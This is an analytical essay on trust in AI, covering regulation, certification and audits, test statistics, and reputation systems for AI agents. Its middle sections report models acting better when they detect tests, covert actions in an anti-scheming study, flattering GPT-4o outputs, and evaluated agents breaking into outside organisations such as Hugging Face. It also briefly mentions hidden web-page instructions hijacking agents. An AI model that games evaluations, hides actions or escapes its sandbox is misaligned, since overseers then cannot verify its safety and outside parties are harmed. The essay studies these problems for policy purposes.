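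Earlier experiments on trust in people had mixed results. Fines raised trust in an imaginary mechanic in Robbins's experiment, but better police did not clearly raise trust in a stranger in the experiment by Spadaro and colleagues. On AI, Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey experiment on policing by Schiff and colleagues as a sign that citizens respond to the institutions around a system as well as to its technical features.

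Even a clear result from such an experiment would show only how people react to a paragraph about an inspectorate, and few people read about inspectorates outside the laboratory. A better test might be to compare two neighbouring regions, one of which introduces inspections a year before the other, and ask people in both how much they trust AI and what they know about the change.

### When distrust is justified

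Knowles and Richards think the public has good reason to distrust AI until proper regulation exists. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that people can have good reason to distrust it even after that. They imagine a health insurer that uses software to estimate a woman's risk of various illnesses, and raises her premium or refuses to insure her as a result. Independent agencies have certified the software, but she will probably distrust it anyway. She may be right to, because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate her risk, even if it never does. She might also object that she can't see how the software calculates her risk, or that a machine should never make such a decision.

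A certificate could fail to protect a customer. Suppose a regulator accepts programs whose estimates are within 10 percent of the true cost of care on average. Of two approved programs, one estimates 5 percent too low and the other 5 percent too high. An insurer that chooses the second and bases its premiums on it will charge a customer whose care costs $4,000 a year an extra $200. With 100,000 such customers, it takes in an extra $20 million a year without breaking any rule. The certificate would not prevent this, though competition from other insurers might.

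Paaßen and colleagues define *healthy distrust* as a careful or negative attitude, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. If the woman's doctor used the same program to decide which tests she needed, she might welcome it. Trust and distrust are not simply opposites, so she can also trust the program to predict illness and distrust what the insurer does with the prediction. People who oversee AI need some distrust. For example, a nurse who never expects the triage tool to fail has little reason to look closely at the patients. Psychologists have found that distrustful people do better in unusual situations where routine strategies fail, though distrust can also lead people to reject correct information.

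A defender of Knowles and Richards could reply that good regulation covers uses as well as programs. Their definition includes rules that make organisations use AI responsibly, and a legislature could forbid insurers to set premiums with such scores. That would resolve this example but not the general problem, because laws permit many things that are bad for some of the people they affect. Insurers can legally charge motorists more after an accident, for instance. The woman may be right to trust the regulator to keep the insurer within the law, and also right to expect the insurer to act against her interests in ways the law allows.

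Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that distrusting an AI system does little by itself to help a person. She needs some basis for her distrust, such as her own experience or a news report, and she has to trust that basis instead. Many people lack the time or knowledge to find one. Even those who have good reasons may be unable to act on them, because an employer or a welfare office requires them to accept the system. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that institutions and regulation are needed where individuals can do too little, a position quite close to that of Knowles and Richards.

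They also consider the objection that distrust delays useful technology. They answer that AI has already been involved in enough discrimination, surveillance and data theft to justify taking time over each new use. This is persuasive for the insurer's pricing, but less so for a program that finds cancers earlier, because the delay would harm some patients.

### Trust in rules that may not work

A survey can show whether people trust AI, but not whether they should. Policy debates often blur this difference. The University of Sydney's *Time for Trust* observes that "trust in AI" often comes to mean systems that meet technical standards there, and it quotes a 2023 British government paper warning that people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it. A government with that worry benefits from reassuring publicity whether or not the systems improve, so this kind of facework can help a bad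 regulator as well as a good one.

A bank's customers have little reason to feel safer just because the bank has banned its staff from using generative AI, which produces text or images on request. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 67 percent of employees who used AI and said their employer had such a ban reported breaking rules or putting company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools, compared with 33 percent of those whose employer had no policy. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because nobody can break a policy that doesn't exist, and employers may introduce bans where misuse is already common. Even so, the answers suggest that employees' conduct can differ considerably from the rules.

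Knowles and Richards reply that an institution that tries to earn trust has to become more trustworthy. This is true only if people can tell a regulator that works from one that only appears to, but their argument began with the premise that the public can't judge AI for itself. They could say that a regulator is easier to judge than thousands of AI systems. It is a single body, its fines and bans are public, and journalists and lawyers can examine its decisions.

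Publicising a regulator's decisions helps, but it doesn't show how many harmful systems the regulator missed. Random testing could provide an estimate. Suppose the regulator bans ten harmful systems in a year and publicises every case, as Knowles and Richards recommend. If an independent laboratory then tested 200 systems chosen at random from the 10,000 still in use and found four of them harmful, there would probably be about 200 harmful systems left, and the regulator would have caught roughly one in twenty.

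## Testing, certification and audit of AI systems

Testing 200 randomly chosen programs helps a regulator only if the laboratory can tell harmful programs from safe ones, and certification depends on the same ability. An examiner tests a product, or inspects the company that makes it, and certifies that it meets a standard, so that people can use products they can't examine themselves. This has worked well for medicines and aircraft, and some AI developers want governments to copy it. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He proposed that the most advanced AI models be tested and audited as airplanes are, and that the government block the release of those that fail.

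### What a patient relies on when she swallows a tablet

The woman with high blood pressure can't test her tablets. Suppose the manufacturer tried the drug on 3,000 volunteers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined the results before anyone could sell it. The FDA's approval is worth much to her only if four things are at least roughly true.

The tablet a patient takes must be the same drug that the volunteers took, so manufacturers test their batches and the FDA inspects factories. The drug's effect on the volunteers must also predict its effect on the patient. It usually does, because the patient's body resembles theirs and a drug acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. There must be an agreed standard for success, in this case a fall in blood pressure large enough to outweigh the side effects. The examiner must also be independent, so that it can refuse approval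 without suffering for it.

None of the four premises holds perfectly. If a side effect harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 volunteers has a 74 percent chance of missing it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and sometimes withdraw a drug they had approved. But the premises are close enough to true that she is right to rely on the approval.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

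Copies of an AI model are identical, and an inspector can confirm this in seconds by comparing the files. This gives AI one advantage over medicine, where no two batches of tablets are exactly alike.

However, an agent's behavior depends on more than its model. In the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that test results may depend substantially on how evaluators set up the system, including its tools and memory. They want every evaluation report to record the version, the surroundings and the task. The hospital pharmacist's agent might pass every test while it can order only from three approved wholesalers, but she would learn little from those results about how the same model would behave with an email account and $40,000 to spend.

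Models also change quickly. If an examiner needs six weeks and the developer releases a new version every month, each certificate describes a version that customers no longer use. Aircraft designs change too, and regulators must approve a major change before an airline can fly with it. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. The exemption makes sense for a credit-scoring model that a bank retrains every quarter on new data. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can list beforehand all the ways that retraining might alter it.

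In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. According to Bengio and colleagues, it also affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. OpenAI's evaluations had not caught the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. It later said that some of its testers had found the model slightly off, but that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release.

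If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, others can retrain it and remove its safeguards, and a certificate for the original does not apply to these modified copies.

One way around these difficulties is to certify the limits around an agent instead of the model inside it. If the hospital's payment software blocks payments to anyone except the three wholesalers, engineers can test that block as they would any other software, and it should still work if the hospital installs a different model next year. But the certificate would cover only what the limits prevent, so it wouldn't show whether the agent orders the right drug.

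### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an examiner gives an agent 3,000 tasks and it does nothing harmful in any of them. Its true failure rate could be zero. It could also be one in 1,000, because a system that fails that often still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. If p is the probability of failure on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

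(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 percent. Any higher failure rate would make the clean record less likely than that. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is very close to 3/n when n is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

The table applies it to an agent that carries out 10 million tasks a day for all its users together.

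| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 10 |

To claim a failure rate below one in a million, the examiner therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the examiner needs about 4.7 million trials in total to make the same claim.

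Numbers like these would be unattainable in a drug trial but are feasible for software. If each task takes ten minutes, 5,000 copies of the agent could finish three million in just over four days. Making the trials valid evidence is much harder, because the rule assumes that they reflect real conditions, that they are independent, that somebody notices every failure, and that the model stays the same afterwards.

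Real conditions include situations that test designers didn't think of. Suppose one real task in 10,000 resembles the roofer's discovery of the rotten beam, and the agent does something harmful in half of those. It would then fail once in every 20,000 tasks, 50 times the claimed bound, but a test set without such situations would never reveal it. An average failure rate also offers little reassurance about attackers, because they look for the worst case instead of choosing requests at random. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

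Trials can also easily fail to be independent. If the three million trials are really 1,000 scenarios with 3,000 small variations each, and the model tends to handle all versions of a scenario alike, they may provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials, which would show only that the failure rate is probably below three in 1,000. If the checker, which may be another AI model, misses half the failures, the examiner needs six million clean trials instead of three million.

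Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Proving this by test flights alone would take about three billion hours, so engineers also test the parts, work out how failures combine, and add backups. If each of two independent parts fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish such low rates even for conventional software. Engineers also largely can't calculate an AI model's failure rate the way they do an aircraft's, because they can't yet divide the model into parts with known failure rates. A second model can act as a backup, but if both learned from similar data, they may well make the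 same mistakes.

### Systems that recognise a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would also have come back clean, because the software would have detected them too.

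Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that it behaved better when it thought it was. They could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

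Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo concluded its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. They also cite research in which models changed their behavior after noticing signs of an evaluation.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but never in a task it identifies as a test. If it identifies nine tests in ten, the examiner will measure a rate of one in 10,000. If it identifies all of them, the measured rate will be zero, however many trials the examiner runs. The 3/n rule accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for this bias, which more trials do not reduce.

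If a model recognizes a test, that doesn't by itself mean it is hiding anything. It may behave more carefully during the test and still behave well in real use. A model that often mistakes real tasks for tests might even behave better in real use, as a mayor might when any contract could be audited. But this protection lasts only as long as the model can't distinguish tests from real tasks. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how reliably future systems could do so if the tests are well designed.

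Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on real roads. The equivalent for AI is to make tests more like ordinary work and to keep monitoring the systems once they are in use. Monitoring is probably more dependable, because it examines ordinary use directly rather than an imitation of it, but it finds some failures only after they have hurt someone.

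### Evaluations that reached outside systems

In 2026, agents from at least two developers got into other organisations' computers during evaluations. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

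Unlike the volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take a risk. The incidents also weaken the case for certifying an agent's limits instead of the agent. The developers had meant to isolate these systems, but the isolation failed, so an examiner would have to test such limits against agents at least as capable as the ones they will contain.

METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, which makes their conduct hard to interpret. An agent working in a hospital has no score to discover, so it might never do anything similar, but it might also treat some other obstacle the same way. The evaluations still revealed serious misconduct, which shows that a model's awareness of being tested doesn't guarantee that the test will find nothing wrong.

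### What counts as passing

To count failures, an examiner has to know what a failure is. Aircraft regulators require a wing to carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can watch whether it breaks. No comparable standard exists for an AI agent that writes to suppliers. The agent fails if it says that patients will die tonight when they won't, but examiners might disagree about whether "patients could be at risk" is also a failure.

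*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences defined and measured trustworthiness. Most of the work concentrated on technical attributes such as robustness and transparency, and paid less attention to the people and organisations around a system. The paper describes trustworthiness as a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it, so a better test can't settle what it means.

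Governments can set requirements for AI systems by law, and the EU has gone furthest in doing so. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that prices health insurance, in areas such as risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. European standards bodies fell behind schedule in turning these requirements into technical standards, which was one reason the European Commission proposed a delay. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the insurance software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

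Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it covers developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million a year, and the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. The similar laws in California and New York do not require outside audits.

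The Illinois auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework that the developer itself wrote and published. One company's framework might bar the release of any model that could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, while another's might require only that senior managers discuss the risk first. Both frameworks would have to address the risk, but both companies could pass the audit. The audit is therefore closer to an audit of a company's accounts than to the approval of a drug. It can usefully show that a company keeps its promises without showing that its models are safe.

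California has begun by regulating AI auditors. AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, requires the state to open a register of them by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires them to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This qualification is realistic. The Assembly committee quotes a letter in which business groups that opposed an earlier version of the bill called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Bengio and colleagues, who have less reason to resist audits, also call the field immature.

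A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for organisations that assess AI systems. According to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, working groups will help identify safety standards. An earlier version of the bill gave this work to a seven-member commission, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The objection applies to any general standard for AI, because a rule precise enough to test usually covers only one use, such as ranking patients in an emergency department.

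### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Even when a standard is precise, it can be unclear what passing it shows about a system. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the Act treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust and promised too much. Trust also depends on things such as which institution uses the system and what people think of that institution. People might not trust a system that meets every requirement, or they might trust it more than it deserves because it carries the EU's mark.

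A defender of the Act can reply that every safety regime works this way. The FDA approves drugs that will harm some patients because it judges that the benefits are greater. Aircraft regulators accept a risk of catastrophic failure if it is low enough. Regulators could not certify anything if they had to rule out all risk.

I find no good answer to this in the case of the tablet.

The patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, and she can refuse. The insurer gains from its software's scores while its customers bear the mistakes, so the people who assess a risk can find it acceptable when the people exposed to it do not. The FDA also judges for itself, in public, whether a risk is acceptable, whereas under the AI Act the company that sells the software will often make that judgment. The reply therefore answers the objection to acceptable risk as a standard, but not the worry about who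 decides what is acceptable.

### Who hires the examiner

Outside examiners matter partly because a company may not consider a fault in its own system to be one. The Assembly committee recalls that in the 1980s American Airlines' booking system listed the airline's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. When Congress investigated, the airline's president defended the practice as the reason the airline had built the system.

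Fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on medicines, but the FDA stays fairly independent because a company that dislikes its decision can't hire a different regulator. An examiner's independence probably depends more on who can choose and dismiss it than on who pays it.

Aviation shows how certification can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing made a flight-control function on the 737 MAX more powerful during development, and many of the officials responsible did not fully understand the change. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that delegating certification work this way created inherent conflicts of interest. Governments that model AI regulation on aviation would need to avoid copying this arrangement.

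Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own systems. Medical devices and some other products need assessment by an outside body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. In Illinois, the developer hires and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the text of the bill before it became law, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer publishes the report and must justify any redactions. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The law gives injured people no right to sue, so any compensation has to come through other means.

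California's rules are similar. A company may pay its auditor reasonable compensation, but auditors can't examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version doesn't.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who can remove the examiner |
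|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of a drug | The law | Drug companies and taxpayers | Not the company |
| AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems | Nobody; the provider assesses itself | The provider | Does not apply |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, by hiring another firm |
| California AB 1405 | The company, from the state's register | Usually the company | The company; the state can also strike auditors off |

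The Illinois entry on removal is an inference, because the terms that Latham & Watkins list include no fixed period of appointment. Being able to choose its auditor gives a developer considerable power, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose there are five qualified firms, and each has a 70 percent chance of failing a developer with weak controls. If they judge independently, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one would pass it. A developer that can guess which firm would pass it can hire that firm without bribing anyone. Shapiro's paradox, that guardians are trustees too, largely applies to AI auditors.

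The voluntary commitments are weaker still. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could see far more than an auditor who visits once a year, including unreleased models, but no law would stop the company from asking them to leave.

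Anthropic's proposals for legislation go further than its pledge. According to the Assembly committee's summary, evaluators would be largely free to publish their concerns. The government could fund the evaluators or arrange a common pool, so that none depended on a single developer.

There is good evidence that such a change can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

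The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking was also simple, because a second inspector could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI auditor's work would be much harder to recheck, because there is currently no agreed limit and the model may have changed since the first inspection.

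## Identity and reputation for AI agents

People often judge strangers by their records instead of having them examined. A buyer who sees that 400 earlier customers received what they paid for has evidence from real sales, which test designers find hard to imitate. AI agents can collect ratings too, and software developers have already set up public registries for them. But a record is useful only if people know whom or what it describes, and that is much harder to establish for an agent than for a person.

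### How a record keeps a seller honest

Suppose a man who sells lenses online expects to earn $100 from future customers, who choose him for his good ratings. A buyer has just paid him, and he could gain $50 by sending nothing. If a bad rating would end his business, he would lose $100 to gain $50, so he sends the lens. But if he could buy a new account with equally good ratings for one cent, he could keep the $50 and still earn the $100 from future customers. He could then cheat again under the new name.

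Let G be his gain from cheating, F the future earnings he would lose with his record, C the cost of an equally good new record, and r the chance that a cheated buyer reports him. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

G < r × (the smaller of F and C)

In the example, the seller gains $50 by cheating (G), and a bad rating loses him at most $100 (F). If only four cheated buyers in ten leave a bad rating, his expected loss is at most $40, so he does better by cheating. For ratings to deter him, he must have one lasting identity, so that they stay with him. Buyers must rate him honestly and on the same scale, since an average of stars out of five and marks out of 100 is meaningless. Replacing a bad record must also cost him more than he could gain by cheating.

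A trader with a bad record can gain by starting over with an empty one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models strangers who meet at random and can drop a bad name and return as newcomers for free. Cooperation can survive if established traders treat newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. If the lens seller would lose $60 by accepting low prices under a new name until he earned new ratings, he would no longer cheat to gain $50.

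However, every honest newcomer loses $60 too. Friedman and Resnick proved that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement could achieve much more cooperation while names are free. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also proposed that an intermediary give each person a single free name that they can't replace.

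Buyers on eBay seem to pay new sellers less. For *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 percent more for the lots sold under his usual name. That is a modest reward for years of good conduct, but an experiment with one dealer's postcards can't show how much a good record is worth when selling more expensive goods.

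### What an AI agent's identity consists in

A bad rating follows the lens seller because he has one body and usually one legal name. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an AI agent has neither. They distinguish between the trained model, the agent someone configures with instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority a person or company delegates to the agent. A marketplace rating the seller's agent in the camera purchase could attach the rating to the model, the running process, the operator or the account.

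Ratings of a model accumulate quickly because every copy contributes. If 2,000 sellers use the same model and each seller's agent makes five sales a day, the model collects up to 10,000 ratings a day, all of which are evidence about every copy. But a seller who told his agent to lie about an item would add only one bad rating to those thousands, so he would hardly suffer for it. Like a certificate, the record also goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

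A running copy is more like an individual seller, except that it may exist for only a few minutes. The operator can delete a copy that cheats and start another, or run 500 copies at once with the same credential. Most copies would have too short a record for a buyer to learn anything from, and the operator would lose nothing by abandoning one.

Reputation can work for operators because they stay around, want future business, and can change what their agents do. A bad rating gives them a reason to choose a careful model and tell it to be honest, apart from any legal responsibility they may have. However, an operator's record, like a developer's reputation, is weak evidence of how a newly installed agent will behave.

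Marketplaces usually rate accounts because accounts are what they can see. An account keeps its ratings when its model, instructions or even owner changes, so 400 good ratings may have been earned by a setup that no longer exists. Accounts are also easy to sell and to open in large numbers.

A human seller's record helps buyers predict what he will do and gives him something to lose. With an AI agent, the model and its instructions largely determine what the agent does, but the operator bears the loss when customers leave. A good record would therefore have to identify the operator and the exact version of the model and its instructions, and buyers would have to trust it less whenever any of these changed. Each combination would then have fewer ratings, and if a developer released a new version of its model every month, its customers' agents would have only a short record with each version.

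Many organisations are far from keeping such records. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software company that sells tools for managing agents, in which only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys, which are passwords for software. If five of a hospital's agents use the same key, a supplier who receives a false claim about dying patients can't tell which agent sent it.

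### When many agents fail together

Separate ratings can also hide that many agents depend on the same model. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 sales agents on a marketplace use one model, though each has its own account and excellent ratings. If each agent had an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, about nine would fail every day, and hardly ever more than 20. If there were instead a 1 percent chance each day that somebody found a message that makes the model give goods away, all 900 would fail together three or four times a year.

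The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a buyer or marketplace that could easily cope with nine might not survive 900. Until the first bad day, all the agents would have clean records, so checking more of them would not reveal the danger. A buyer who spread her orders over ten highly rated sellers would have much less protection than she thought.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, call dependence on a few models a *cognitive monoculture*. They warn that it could cause cascading failures and market crashes. Reliance on a few standard methods of safety training could have the same effect, since different models might then share the same weaknesses. The researchers did not measure how often agents fail together.

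*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models that picked at random from three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This pattern may not carry over to sales or payments, but it suggests that using several developers' models reduces the risk of shared mistakes less than one would hope.

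### Identifiers, credentials and graduated authority

Most proposals for giving agents a lasting identity begin with an identifier, a name that the agent can prove is its own by signing messages with a secret key. A third party can then issue a *signed credential* for that name, stating, for example, that the agent acts for a certain hospital and may spend up to $40,000. Anyone can check the signature to detect a forged or altered credential.

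Several parts of this system already exist, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Under a Google standard, agents publish a card listing their skills and how to contact them, but operators write these cards and no outsider has to confirm them. Some credentials work only with a secret key, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it. Another design puts a fingerprint of the model and its software version into the identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the document. That would deal with unannounced updates, but each update would require a new document.

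The largest gap is in delegation. If the pharmacist's agent passes the search for stock to a second agent, which passes the order to a third, the supplier needs to know whether a person at the hospital authorised the purchase. Otsuka and colleagues found no protocol in use that could prove this three or four steps down the chain. They also stress that a valid credential doesn't show what an agent will do. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them while its credential still passes every check.

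Websites have had the same limitation for decades. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the site named in the address, but a swindler can get a genuine certificate for his own site. Certificate issuers are guardians in Shapiro's sense, and they can fail too. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company soon went bankrupt. The system recovered because a few browser makers could exclude a bad issuer, and a registry for agents would also need someone with that power.

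Because credentials are weak evidence of conduct, Tomašev and colleagues would combine them with a record of completed work. Whoever gives an agent a task would sign a receipt when the agent finishes it properly, and the receipts would form a portfolio. A translation agent could show that it had translated legal documents well, which is more useful than an overall score. An agent's authority would grow with its reputation. New agents would face limits on the value of their transactions and compulsory human oversight, while agents with good records would work with little intervention. If an agent's score suddenly dropped, software would cancel its permissions, along with any it had passed on to other agents.

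This *graduated authority* resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, and it limits the damage a new agent can do. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a record by accepting only easy tasks, and that a competitor could report failures that never happened. An operator could also behave well until the limit was high enough to make cheating worthwhile. If the lens seller stands to lose $100 in future earnings, the limit can safely rise to just under $100, provided that cheated buyers always report him. At $150, he would gain more by cheating than he would lose. The limit should therefore depend on what the operator would lose, which may not be closely related to how many tasks the agent has completed.

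Even without fraud, a record that an agent earns under tight limits may, like a test result, be a poor guide to how it will behave under loose ones. Tomašev and colleagues proposed their design without testing it.

### A public registry that anyone can join

One reputation system for agents, ERC-8004, has been running long enough for researchers to study it. It is a technical standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company controls it. It started on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent for a small fee, and anyone can rate it except its owner and the accounts the owner has authorised to run it. Another registry for independent checks of agents' work was not yet operating.

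In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch on each chain until 13 May 2026. They also collected the files that describe the agents, the fees people paid and many of the payments connected with agents. The registries listed 173,473 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
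|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
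| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the registered agents were ready for use. The second row counts services listed in the files, which may or may not have been working, although the study's abstract describes them as live. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents had no link to a file. The files of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, contained the same description of a trading agent. An empty registration is not necessarily dishonest, since people may reserve a name before they build anything, and some platforms register thousands of names to give to users.

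The ratings met none of the conditions for a useful record. They were not comparable, because the registry accepts almost any number and lets reviewers decide what it measures. Under the label "review", some people scored agents out of five and others out of 100. Other entries recorded an agent's revenue in dollars. The identities were not firmly attached to anyone either, because each registered agent is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings transfer to the buyer.

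The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, which is easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero. A maximum of 100 would prevent this trick but not a slower version, because a manipulator could still lift the average to t by adding

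n(t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90, at a total cost of less than three cents on Base. For the median agent on each blockchain, one was enough.

Reviewers also didn't have to show that they had ever dealt with the agent. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings included no proof of a payment or a task. On Base, 93.8 percent of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents there usually receive.

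### How far the findings reach

The shares of fake reviewers are less certain than the other figures, because Xiong and colleagues inferred them by flagging reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds, directly or through other accounts, from the same source. One person who sets up 50 accounts would leave this pattern, but so might 50 strangers who withdrew money from the same cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers excluded funds that came from automated contracts but don't discuss exchanges.

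The largest groups behaved in ways that unconnected customers probably would not, which makes coordination much more likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts funded from the same source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. On Base, one operator paid for 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts did nothing afterwards.

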